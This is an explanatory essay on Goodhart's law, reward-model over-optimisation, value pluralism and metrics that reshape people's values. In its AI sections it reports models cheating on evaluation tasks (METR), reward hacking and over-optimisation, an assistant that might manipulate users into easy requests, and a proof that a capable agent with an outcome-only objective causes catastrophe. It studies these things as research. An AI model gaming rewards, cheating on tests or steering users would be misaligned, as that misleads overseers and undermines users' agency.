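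An invented example shows why thick tails matter. A publisher ranks a million manuscripts with a program that judges quality well, except that a fault gives one manuscript in every thousand an enormous score regardless of quality. Only 0.2% of the top half have faulty scores, but all of the top 1,000 do, so a publisher that keeps only those 1,000 does no better than if it had chosen at random. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case, the goal likewise falls back to the level that random choice would have achieved.

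Even a very high correlation between proxy and goal offers limited protection when errors are thick-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that at a correlation of 0.99, it is risky to select a group smaller than the top 14%. At 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half. Their rough formula for normal errors allows much stricter selection, down to one option in about 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99.

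El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already watched. The measure used to compare algorithms underestimated how quickly the user's tastes would shift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between the measure and the goal was 0.8, but the algorithm that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, when the best available score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say this simple example is suggestive but not compelling evidence about real systems.

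When the errors are unrelated to the goal, as they have been so far, the thick-tailed examples end up no worse than choosing at random. The outcome can be much worse if the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. On a shopping site, for example, the sellers of the worst products may buy the most fake reviews, so picking the highest-rated product could be worse than picking one at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

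Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this dependence between goal and error more closely. When both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error, dependence changes the goal's share of an extreme score but not the type of outcome. With a variance of 4 for the goal and 1 for the error, that share is about 80% if the two are independent and about 71% if their covariance is 1. In both cases, the goal rises without limit as the proxy does, even though the correlation between them among the top candidates falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart.

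They also give a thick-tailed example in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. They reserve the word "strong" for this outcome, a stricter use than in the 2024 paper. In this example, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, so a thinner tail is not always safer. This is one constructed case, and they do not claim that every thick-tailed error behaves this way. In practice, people seldom know how thick the tails of their errors are, let alone how those errors relate to a goal they cannot measure.

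### Over-optimisation in AI

Researchers can watch these effects happen in artificial intelligence. Companies that build chatbots cannot ask a person to judge every answer during training, so they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to score well with the reward model, which is a proxy for what people want.

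Gao and colleagues measured how far a proxy could be optimised before it did harm. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity needed, so a large reward model, called the gold model, stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and used these as proxies. In one version of the experiment, a chatbot wrote n answers to each question and a program kept the one with the highest proxy score. As n grew, the gold score of the selected answers rose at first and later fell.

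The gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones. Here α is the initial benefit of optimising and β is the rate at which that benefit wears off. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a later experiment with n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation.

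The gold score fell, so ordinary noise could not be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues thought extremal Goodhart was mostly responsible. Their experiment also left out an important source of error. The gold model represented people's recorded choices, which may differ from what they want. If the people who compare answers overlook something valuable, both the gold model and the proxy will omit it, and the gold score can rise even when that valuable thing is lost.

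*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also describes over-optimisation in chatbots trained directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold model. The chatbots tended to write longer answers, but correcting the objective for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

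More human feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of that law, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, growth with the logarithm fits the data about equally well, but the data clearly rule out growth as fast as the square root of the number of comparisons. The amount of optimisation the proxy can support grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human judges.

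Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because they thought their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy. They warned that their formulas might fail once models became capable enough. Cheating now affects some of the tests that researchers use to track AI progress. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete half the time. In June 2026 METR found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. The estimate is higher if a successful cheat counts as a completed task than if it counts as a failure, and researchers cannot tell from the raw test score which method is right.

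Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to systems far more capable than today's. They consider a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe with almost any objective of this kind, because specifying a safe one would take an impractical amount of information. The danger comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". A robot that moves at random will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless, whereas one with superhuman abilities and the wrong objective could rearrange the world to meet that objective. Limiting the agent's capabilities to the right degree would give valuable results instead.

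The proof assumes an idealised agent that knows its environment and finds the best plan for its objective. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most examples of AI systems exploiting their objectives have so far been benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. The proof shows how the problem could grow with capability, but not that any existing system meets its conditions.

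### Where the argument fails

The theorems about omitted goods assume that cutting an omitted good always frees something the optimiser can use. This is false when the omitted good supports the measured one.

A hypothetical website has ten staff, who each either moderate comments or sell advertising. Advertisers pay more to appear beside civil comments, so revenue is sellers × (2 + moderators). Revenue is 10 × 2 = 20 with no moderators and reaches its maximum of 6 × 6 = 36 with four. A program that maximises only revenue will therefore choose four moderators, even though civility does not appear in its objective.

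The program may still keep too few moderators. If each moderator also gives users 4 units of benefit that never reach the accounts, total value is 36 + 16 = 52 with four moderators and 32 + 24 = 56 with six. The program stops at four because it protects civility only while doing so raises the value recorded in the accounts. The loss here is modest, unlike the collapse in Theorem 1, so it matters whether a real omitted good supports the measured one, competes with it, or does each at different levels.

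Growth can also offset the loss. The recommender model has a fixed resource limit, but a company that raises its revenue can buy more capacity. If optimisation paid for doubling the limit from 100 to 200, the end state would be (10, 10, 0, 0), with utility of 20, up from 16 at the start. A defender of measured optimisation could accept Theorem 1 and still prefer this outcome to leaving the system alone. But people who particularly valued diversity or community would have lost them entirely, and total utility cannot show whether the extra revenue made up for that.

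Mild pressure is another exception. Theorem 2 describes what happens eventually, but many systems stop before then because managers lose interest, customers leave or the budget runs out. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) compare failures of proxies in neuroscience, economics and ecology. They argue that selecting on an imperfect proxy always creates pressure that tends to make the proxy worse, but find that the result is "often only a partial failure or divergence". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the collapse by revising the proxy as conditions change.

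The disagreement is then partly about whether anyone can tell when to stop optimising. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation. Its reasoning is that the gap between what developers intend and what a trained system does is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder outcome. The paper infers this from what is unknown about the gap and does not measure it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that a proxy with thick-tailed error is still good if the goal has an even thicker tail.

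Gao and colleagues' results are also some evidence against it, because their formulas predicted where the gold score would peak for reward models of different sizes. They could make these predictions because they could measure the gold score. A company that optimises a real service has no such score for the goods its objective leaves out, so it could pass the peak while every metric it tracked was still improving.

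## The pluralist view

A company might try to measure the goods its objective leaves out. Suppose a clinic could measure everything its patients care about, exactly and at no cost. It would know how many patients it would see under every possible timetable, and how much continuity of care and trust each would provide. Pluralists think there might still be no best timetable, because there may be no fact about how much continuity an extra appointment is worth.

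### Three separate claims

Philosophers use "incommensurable" for what Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls "a jumble of loosely related ideas", three of which matter for optimisation.

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended value pluralism, the claim that there are several basic values. If someone gives up some liberty to reduce inequality, the gain in justice may make up for the loss, but Berlin insisted that it is still a loss of liberty.

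A stronger claim is that some values have no common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone for whom oatmeal is clearly a better breakfast than cereal, though it is impossible to say by how much.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz made the strongest pluralist claim, that sometimes neither of two options is better than the other and yet they are not equally good. Raz called such options incommensurable, but "unrankable" avoids confusion with the weaker claim that they cannot be measured on a common scale.

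Pluralism does not imply that options cannot be ranked. A superb concert and a dull museum offer different kinds of value, but the concert clearly makes the better afternoon. Someone who recognises only one basic value might also face options that cannot be ranked. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so perhaps a short, refined pleasure cannot be ranked against a long, crude one.

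The last two claims cause different problems for an optimiser. A program that picks the best of several certain outcomes needs only a ranking, so it will pick the same timetable whether it scores three of them 3, 2 and 1 or 300, 2 and 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, an even chance of the best or the worst timetable averages 2, the same as the middle one for certain. With scores of 300, 2 and 1, the gamble averages 150.5, so the program would choose it. If there is no common scale, there is no basis for calling either set of scores correct. Adding up scores across different people raises the same problem. If some options can't be ranked against each other, the program may not even be able to pick the best of several certain outcomes.

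### The small-improvement argument

Raz imagines a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and to whom neither career seems better. She can test whether they are equally good by imagining a small improvement to one of them, because improving either of two equal options makes it the better one. A £20 note is worth the same as two £10 notes, for example, so adding a penny to either side makes that side worth more. If the law firm offered her another £1,000 a year, she might well find that neither career seemed better even then, which would suggest that the two were not equally good to begin with.

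If so, she accepts three statements:

1. Law is neither better nor worse than music.
2. Law with the extra £1,000 is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra £1,000 is not better than music.

If law and music were equally good, then by the second statement the better-paid legal career would be better than music. But by the third statement, it is not. So law is neither better than music, nor worse, nor equal to it.

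Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the Small-Improvement Argument and credits Ronald de Sousa with introducing it. One objection is that the extra money might make law a better legal career without making it a better career. Chang replies that the argument also applies to two legal careers, one in public-interest law and one in corporate law, compared only as legal careers.

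By the same argument, no objective function can represent this person's judgements. If the function gives law and music different scores, it ranks one above the other, which she does not do. If it gives them the same score, it must rank better-paid law above music, because better-paid law scores higher than law, and she does not make that judgement either.

### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

One objection to the argument is that one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and she does not know which. Very different careers are hard to compare, so she could easily be wrong.

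Chang replies with a case in which ignorance is less plausible. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the first, but still not better than the coffee. She does not seem to have missed any fact about her own taste. Chang accepts that this reply does not automatically extend to careers or government policies, where people have less authority over their judgements. But she thinks anyone who appeals to ignorance there has to explain why careful people make the same mistake so often.

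She also gives a version of the argument that does not depend on judgements about a particular pair of options. It starts with a legal career that pays so little that it is clearly worse than the career in music, and raises the pay a dollar at a time until law is clearly better. A single dollar surely cannot take law straight from worse to better, so at some salary in between it is neither worse nor better. The two careers cannot be exactly equal at that salary either, because law would then be worse with 50 cents less and better with 50 cents more, and a single dollar would have taken it from worse to better.

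This reasoning resembles an old puzzle about baldness, in which one hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald. The philosopher John Broome thinks that "better" is vague in much the same way. On his view, it is neither true nor false that law is better than music at the middle salaries, just as it is neither true nor false of some men that they are bald. Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness. Supporters of this reading add that it is simpler, because everyone already accepts that words can be vague. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability cannot coexist, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument depends on a controversial principle with many apparent counterexamples.

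Chang's own view is that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She supposes that neither was, and that they were not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, and ends with a terrible sculptor she calls Talentlessi. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang thinks a small change in a single respect cannot make comparable things incomparable. Working back up the series one sculptor at a time, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

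Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". If that phrase has borderline cases, many small steps could lead from clearly comparable pairs to incomparable ones, even though no single step seems to make the difference.

The dispute matters less to a software designer than to philosophers, because in each case the program's scores are more definite than the designer can justify. If the problem is ignorance, a complete ranking exists but the designer doesn't know it, and further research might help. If the problem is vagueness, "better" can be made precise in several acceptable ways, and a designer who fixes the weights has picked one of them. If the options are on a par or incomparable, fixing the weights creates a ranking where there was none.

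### Choosing without a best option

The definition of an optimum that Carissimo and Korecki give requires a total order, the mathematical name for a ranking without gaps. A partial order allows gaps. Suppose the clinic has three possible timetables, with these invented figures:

| Timetable | Patients seen per week | Visits with the patient's usual doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 500 | 40% |
| B | 400 | 80% |
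| C | 380 | 70% |

B is better than C on both measures, so the manager can discard C. If she finds that A and B cannot be ranked against each other, no option is better than either of them, but neither is the best.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising from maximising, which people usually treat as the same. Optimising means choosing an option that is at least as good as every other, while maximising means choosing one that is not worse than any other. With a total order, the two are equivalent. At the clinic, A and B are both maximal, but neither is optimal.

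Sen applies the distinction between optimal and maximal choices to the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better. The donkey has no optimal choice, but either haystack is maximal, and starving is worse than both. Raz similarly thinks that when reasons support two unrankable options, choosing either is justified. Chang disagrees when the options are truly incomparable, because she thinks a justified choice requires some positive relation between them. This is one reason parity matters to her.

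If Sen is right, the manager can choose either A or B without being irrational, but the program should not treat them as tied. Carissimo and Korecki describe a customer who refuses to compare apples with oranges and can afford ten apples, five of each, or one apple and nine oranges. They call him indifferent, but an indifferent customer would take the ten apples if the stallholder added a free grape, whereas someone who cannot compare the fruit might still hesitate. Similarly, a program that scores A and B equally will choose A every week if A saves a pound on printing.

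Choosing between options that cannot be ranked is harder when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one scholarship scheme tosses a coin to give a student a place in either law or music, plus £1,000 either way. A second scheme uses the same toss but assigns the opposite subject and no money. The first scheme seems better, because she gets one of the same two places plus £1,000. Yet however the coin lands, she cannot say she did better than she would have under the second scheme, because neither subject with the money can be ranked against the other without it. The philosopher Caspar Hare, who introduced the problem, thinks people should choose the gamble with the money. There is still little agreement about this, which is a problem for software that mostly works with probabilities.

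Even the idea of a Pareto improvement needs care. It is natural to say that a change is an improvement if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone else. Brian Hedden shows that this rule can go in circles when some options are on a par. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a career in law or music, with a plus sign for a slightly better-paid version, and neither kind of career is better than the other, with or without the plus:

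| Arrangement | Ann | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Law+ | Law |
| 2 | Law | Music+ |
| 3 | Music+ | Music |
| 4 | Music | Law+ |

Arrangement 1 beats 2, because Ann's legal career is better and Ben's career in law is not worse than one in music. By the same rule, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1, so a program that followed the rule could keep making "improvements" forever. The circle disappears if the rule requires a change to be at least as good for everyone else. But this condition is stricter than not being worse, so fewer changes will pass and more decisions will go back to people.

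### Different ways of valuing

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that goods differ in how people should value them, as well as in how much. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she links a thing's goodness to the attitudes it is rational to take towards it. It is rational to value a tool by using it, a painting by appreciating it and a person by respecting them. If a competent patient refuses an operation, a surgeon who respects him does not count the refusal as a loss of 40 points and operate because the expected benefit is 50.

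A designer can deal with this case by adding a constraint against treating anyone without consent. Constraints are less useful when two obligations conflict. In one of Anderson's examples, a person can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. According to Anderson, someone following ordinary moral thinking would ask what she owes her mother and her friend, without trying to work out which relationship has more value. Anderson thinks there is no good reason to compare their overall values on a common measure.

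Anderson also thinks that comparisons are sometimes pointless, such as ranking every work of art ever made. At other times, people have reason to leave room for whims and moods, such as when deciding how to spend a free Sunday. She holds that if comparing two goods overall serves no practical purpose, it is neither true nor false that one is better.

Chang replies that people sometimes need to make the comparisons Anderson calls pointless, and that few choices are like deciding how to spend a free Sunday. A museum that can afford only one of two paintings has to choose between them, even if it has no use for a complete ranking of art. Chang also points out that two things can be comparable without sharing any particular valuable property. So Anderson's case is stronger against a universal scale than against the comparisons that a particular decision requires.

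Raz thinks that refusing to compare them with money is part of some relationships. Someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month is likely to be indignant. Raz thinks that a person who puts a price on companionship is not capable of having it, though their life may be fulfilling in other ways. He does not think companionship is worth more than any amount of money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason, and he does not think they would be. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That may be a weakness in a general theory of value, but a program that recommends how families should spend their time would still have to take account of such conventions.

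### People do choose

A person can choose between two unrankable options without thinking either is better. Critics say that the clarinettist and the clinic must have weighed the goods against each other, because she eventually took a job and the clinic adopts a timetable. But these choices do not show that either of them ranked the options.

One choice cannot show whether she ranked the careers, but several might. If she slightly preferred music, a large enough rise in the lawyer's salary would change her mind, and if the careers were tied, any rise would lead her to choose law. If she could not rank them, she could go either way over a range of salaries. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites two empirical studies as evidence that people have such incomplete preferences.

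The objection works better against anyone who uses pluralism as an excuse to ignore trade-offs. The clinic gives up either appointments or continuity, whatever its manager believes about value. Its choice implies a rate of exchange between the two, just as the county's spending on road safety implies a price for safety. Pluralists can accept this and add that the rate might reasonably be different next year.

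### Exploitable choices

A more technical objection is that people with incomplete rankings can lose money through a series of choices that each seem acceptable. Suppose the clarinettist has a good orchestral job. Someone offers to swap it for a legal career, and she agrees because neither is better. They then offer to swap the legal career for a slightly worse orchestral job. She can't rank those two either, and agrees again. She would now pay £100 to get her original job back, and if she does, the cycle can start again. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and Johan Gustafsson uses one to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

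According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Elliott Thornley has pointed out that a person can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. The clarinettist may still accept the legal career, but she will then refuse the worse orchestral job because she gave up a better one. Sami Petersen has developed this into a formal rule that protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

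Broome, by contrast, thinks the clarinettist may change her mind, even if this leaves her worse off, provided that she disowns her earlier choice. Her position is puzzling only if she endorses both choices at once. There is also a practical reason not to keep switching careers, since most go well only for people who stick with them.

These replies seem to show that incomplete rankings are not automatically irrational, but Thornley's solution requires remembering which options have been turned down. A program can do this easily, but a hospital whose managers change every two years may find it harder. A new manager could accept a worse version of an option her predecessor turned down.

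### Keeping the objectives separate

Defenders of optimisation can also accept that some goods lack a common scale, and give each good its own objective. The program then discards any option if another is better on at least one measure and worse on none. The remaining options form the efficient frontier, or Pareto front. At the clinic, the program would discard C and show the manager A and B.

This is often a sensible way to use a computer, because nobody has to put a value on continuity of care to reject a timetable that is worse in every way. But the manager still has to choose between A and B. Carissimo and Korecki argue that nothing about the frontier shows which point on it she should choose. They write that "Choosing is a moral process, not a computational one", and there is also the political question of who should choose.

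The method also becomes less helpful as the number of goods grows. Suppose a program scores 1,000 timetables on two measures, with random and unrelated scores. On average only seven or eight timetables will be on the frontier, and a manager can easily look through those. With ten unrelated measures, about 765 will be on it, because most timetables do well on some combination of measures. The list would be shorter if the measures tended to rise together, and longer if they conflicted. Separate objectives also help only with goods that someone has measured.

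### Pluralism in AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that most work on it represents human values as preferences and preferences as a single number, and that both steps lose something. They suggest that people often decide in three stages. People first evaluate the options against separate values, such as political freedom and material security. They then weigh these values against each other as far as the situation allows, which may leave some comparisons unsettled, and finally they choose.

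Someone might be choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a rich country without political freedom. An AI adviser that gave each country a single score would steer her towards the higher-scoring one, even if she had not yet formed a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to represent incomplete preferences like hers.

There are several mathematical ways to do this. One is to give each option a range of scores and call one option better than another only if both ends of its range are higher. If law scores 50–70, better-paid law 51–71 and music 40–80, better-paid law beats law but neither beats music. Another is to keep a list of separate scores for each option and combine them only where people are willing to.

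The usual training method has trouble with options that people cannot rank. Developers often infer scores from people's choices between pairs of options, as in the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied. A common assumption, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, is that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's score and β measures how reliably people choose the higher score. Suppose people choose law over music half the time and better-paid law over law 95% of the time. The formula then gives law and music equal scores, and predicts that people will choose better-paid law over music 95% of the time. But people who cannot rank the two careers might still choose better-paid law over music only about half the time. No set of scores fits all three results, however many choices the developers collect.

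Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that gaps in an AI system's own preferences could make it safer. An assistant that tries to maximise its total reward across all of a user's requests could score higher by persuading the user to ask for easy things. They propose that the assistant should rank two outcomes only if the user makes the same requests at the same times in both. It would then do each task as well as it could, without preferring one series of requests to another. Ranking the series as equal would not be enough, because any small advantage would break the tie. The proposal is still theoretical, and they say it is unclear how to build such preferences into a system at scale.

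Much of the research on pluralistic alignment addresses disagreement between people. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), distinguish models that present a range of reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a particular perspective, and models whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population. These approaches could be useful even if everyone could rank all the options. But they may miss gaps within one person's values, because an even split between two answers could come from two groups with firm opposing views or from people who cannot rank the answers.

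*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises another problem with learning from people's preferences, since people form them partly by interacting with AI systems. If success means only satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects their agency can look the same as one that changes what they want. People facing unrankable options may be especially easy to influence because they have no settled preference. A careers program that nudged all its undecided users towards law could later survey them and find that most had the career they preferred.

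## The view that metrics change what people value

The careers program's undecided users had no settled preference for it to change. People who do know what they want can also come to want something else, and Nguyen (2024) thinks a number can be enough to cause this. The paper, *Value Capture*, begins with a relative's European holiday with two old friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

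This kind of loss is hard to detect. Suppose that before they bought the Fitbits, the couple would have rated an evening at the opera 9 out of 10 and a long walk 5. By those ratings, a holiday of walks would be poor. If they now rate the walk 9 and the opera 3, they will report an excellent holiday, and a survey will show an improvement. The gap between proxy and goal closes because the couple's values have changed, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted goods, people's values stay fixed while the optimiser changes the world.

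### How value capture works

Nguyen's definition has three conditions. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still developing. Their surroundings, often an institution, present some value in an explicit form, typically simplified, standardised or quantified. That form, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

Sometimes a metric replaces values that a person already had, and sometimes the person adopts it instead of forming their own. A metric can also leave a person's stated values alone while changing how they apply them. An academic may still say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her articles by how often other people cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture, and suspects that it is as common as capture of the values themselves.

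People can use a metric without being captured by it. Nguyen imagines a future immigration activist who consults law school rankings because a well-ranked school would give her influence, but who accepts a lower rank for a school that teaches activism. She is using the ranking for her own purposes. She would be captured if her main aim became attending the highest-ranked school possible.

In a preprint of the paper, Nguyen argues that people are vulnerable because clear values have a competitive advantage in private reasoning and public justification. In private, clear goals are easier to act on. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to believe claims that are easy to process, even when the only difference is a more legible font, and Nguyen suggests that numbers benefit from the same effect. Clear goals are also pleasant, as in games, where players know exactly what to do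 and how well they have done.

A number needs little explanation in public. A teacher can tell a meeting in one sentence that test scores rose by four points, but she may need an hour to show that her pupils have become more curious. In Nguyen's experience, even a group that agrees it cares more about curiosity ends up basing its daily decisions on whatever clear metrics are available.

### Autonomy and fit

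In the abstract of his paper, Nguyen presents value capture as a threat to autonomy, because people hand over the continuing work of deciding exactly what they value. He is more hesitant in the paper itself. Many people buy a Fitbit because they expect it to change their motivation, and if it helps them overcome weakness of will, it may give them more control over their lives. In a footnote, Nguyen says he is more undecided about the autonomy argument than about any of his others. He abandoned an earlier version after reading feminist philosophers on how much even autonomous people owe to others.

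Nguyen relies instead on an argument about fit, which draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram. Millgram thinks people discover which specific goals suit them by living with those goals for a while, treating interest as a good sign and boredom as a bad one. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs that he could do delicately, and began to enjoy himself. A climber who adopts the scale and never questions it misses the chance to make this adjustment.

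Groups also need values that fit what they do. Improvising comedians do well by accepting every suggestion and building on it, but Nguyen thinks the same rule would work badly for analytic philosophers because they depend on harsh criticism.

Institutions cannot let everyone adjust their metrics in this way. A teacher's written comments can address one student's plans to be a nurse and another's to be a journalist. An admissions office can't sort thousands of applications by such comments, so it wants grades it can compare quickly. It can want this without wishing to control people, although historians have also studied quantification as a form of power. If Nguyen is right, a better metric will not solve the problem, because any metric that works across a large institution has to ignore local detail.

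Metrics can change what people value even when people write their own targets. Nguyen calls this value swamping. In a slightly fictionalised example from his university, the humanities departments agreed to seek 5% more faculty posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted to push for creative work, but the departments had no measure of creativity that a changing group of representatives could track for years.

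Nguyen described his own value capture while discussing his book *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game* (2026). Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* quotes an interview in which he says he entered philosophy for questions such as the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank journals and departments by status. He became obsessed with moving up the ranking and wrote technical philosophy that bored him. Eventually he realised that he had given up better-paid careers for love of the subject and was writing work he hated.

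His story fits Millgram's account, because his boredom signalled that something had gone wrong. It also shows that people can notice capture and recover from it. A colleague who came to enjoy the technical work would have had no such warning, but it is less clear that they would have lost anything.

### Gaming and capture

Suppose two clinic managers, Ruth and Omar, receive bonuses based on how many patients their clinics see per hour. Both replace long appointments with short ones. Ruth knows that her patients are worse off but wants the money. Omar believes that his clinic has improved, because he judges a clinic by how many patients it sees.

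Ruth is gaming the measure, as public service staff sometimes do with their targets. She still knows what the clinic is for, and if the bonus ended she would have reason to bring back long appointments, whereas Omar would not. The clinics' figures could be identical, and Goodhart's and Campbell's laws could describe both cases, so performance statistics cannot distinguish the two managers.

### Law school rankings

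Nguyen's main example of capture comes from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a book by the American sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. It studies the law school rankings published by the magazine U.S. News & World Report. The book draws on more than 200 anonymous interviews with admissions officers, deans and others, according to a GSRA press article with the same title (2016). Espeland and Sauder also studied online discussions between prospective students.

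As Nguyen summarises their findings, law schools used to pursue different missions, such as academic research, corporate practice or service to poor communities, so applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal career before choosing a school. The rankings gave most weight to new students' grades and test scores and to graduates' employment. Schools that kept a distinctive mission fell in the rankings and quickly lost donations and applicants, and most schools eventually gave up their missions.

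Nguyen accepts that incentives could explain the schools' behaviour even if administrators' values never changed. Contexts' *Rating the Rankings* reports that most educators criticise the rankings' methods and resent their influence but cannot risk ignoring them, so they sound more like Ruth than Omar. Nguyen's case for value capture rests on the applicants. Espeland and Sauder concluded that most of them seemed to care about rank directly, not only because employers do.

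This evidence is suggestive, but it has gaps. The magazine ranks every accredited law school, so there is no unranked group for comparison. The research began in 2003, but Sauder told the University of Iowa's Obermann Center (2013) that schools had started taking the rankings seriously in the mid-1990s, so evidence about earlier applicants must come from memories and older records. People who discuss law schools online may also care unusually strongly about rank.

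An applicant who writes that she wants "the best school" may want it because employers prefer it, and think this too obvious to mention. *Do Rankings Matter?*, by Sauder and Lancaster, treats rankings as a signal when examining their effects on admissions decisions, and people can respond to a signal without changing what they want.

In Nguyen's other example, the incentives are less obvious. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. The committee behind it warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments largely ignored the warning and became very keen to move up the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it. The prestige of a higher rank may have been a sufficient incentive.

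### Surrogation

Accounting researchers have tested a narrower claim in experiments. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) use "surrogation" to mean acting as though a measure were the thing it represents. For example, a hotel manager might come to treat a survey score as if it were her guests' satisfaction. If the survey has no question about noise, she would then buy new lobby furniture to raise the score instead of making the rooms quieter, even though quieter rooms would please guests more.

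Choi and colleagues expected surrogation to be most common among managers paid on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less common among those paid on several. Two experiments supported both predictions. Several measures may help because they sometimes give conflicting results, which reminds people that none of them is the goal.

Pay only partly explains surrogation. Some occurred without a bonus, and even when pursuing the measure cost participants money. Paul Black and colleagues later found that showing managers a measure can cause surrogation even if their pay does not depend on it.

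In a 2019 study, Jeremiah Bentley found that people who were paid based on a measure distorted their decisions in order to raise it, then changed their beliefs about how closely it was connected to the outcome. They may have changed their beliefs to feel consistent. If so, Ruth could start by gaming her target and later come to share Omar's view of it. Participants who could explain their decisions in writing distorted them less and changed their beliefs less.

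These experiments are better evidence that people make mistakes than that their values change. The hotel manager may still care about her guests, and she might choose the quieter rooms once someone points out that the survey omits noise. Surrogation is closer to application capture than to the outright replacement of a goal.

### A fine for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested whether a small fine would make parents more punctual at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which they observed for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind if a parent was late. The study bears on whether attaching a number to an act can change how people see it, although the number was a price rather than a metric.

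After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They removed it twelve weeks later. These are the average numbers of late collections per centre each week, calculated from the published data:

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
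| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After its removal (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

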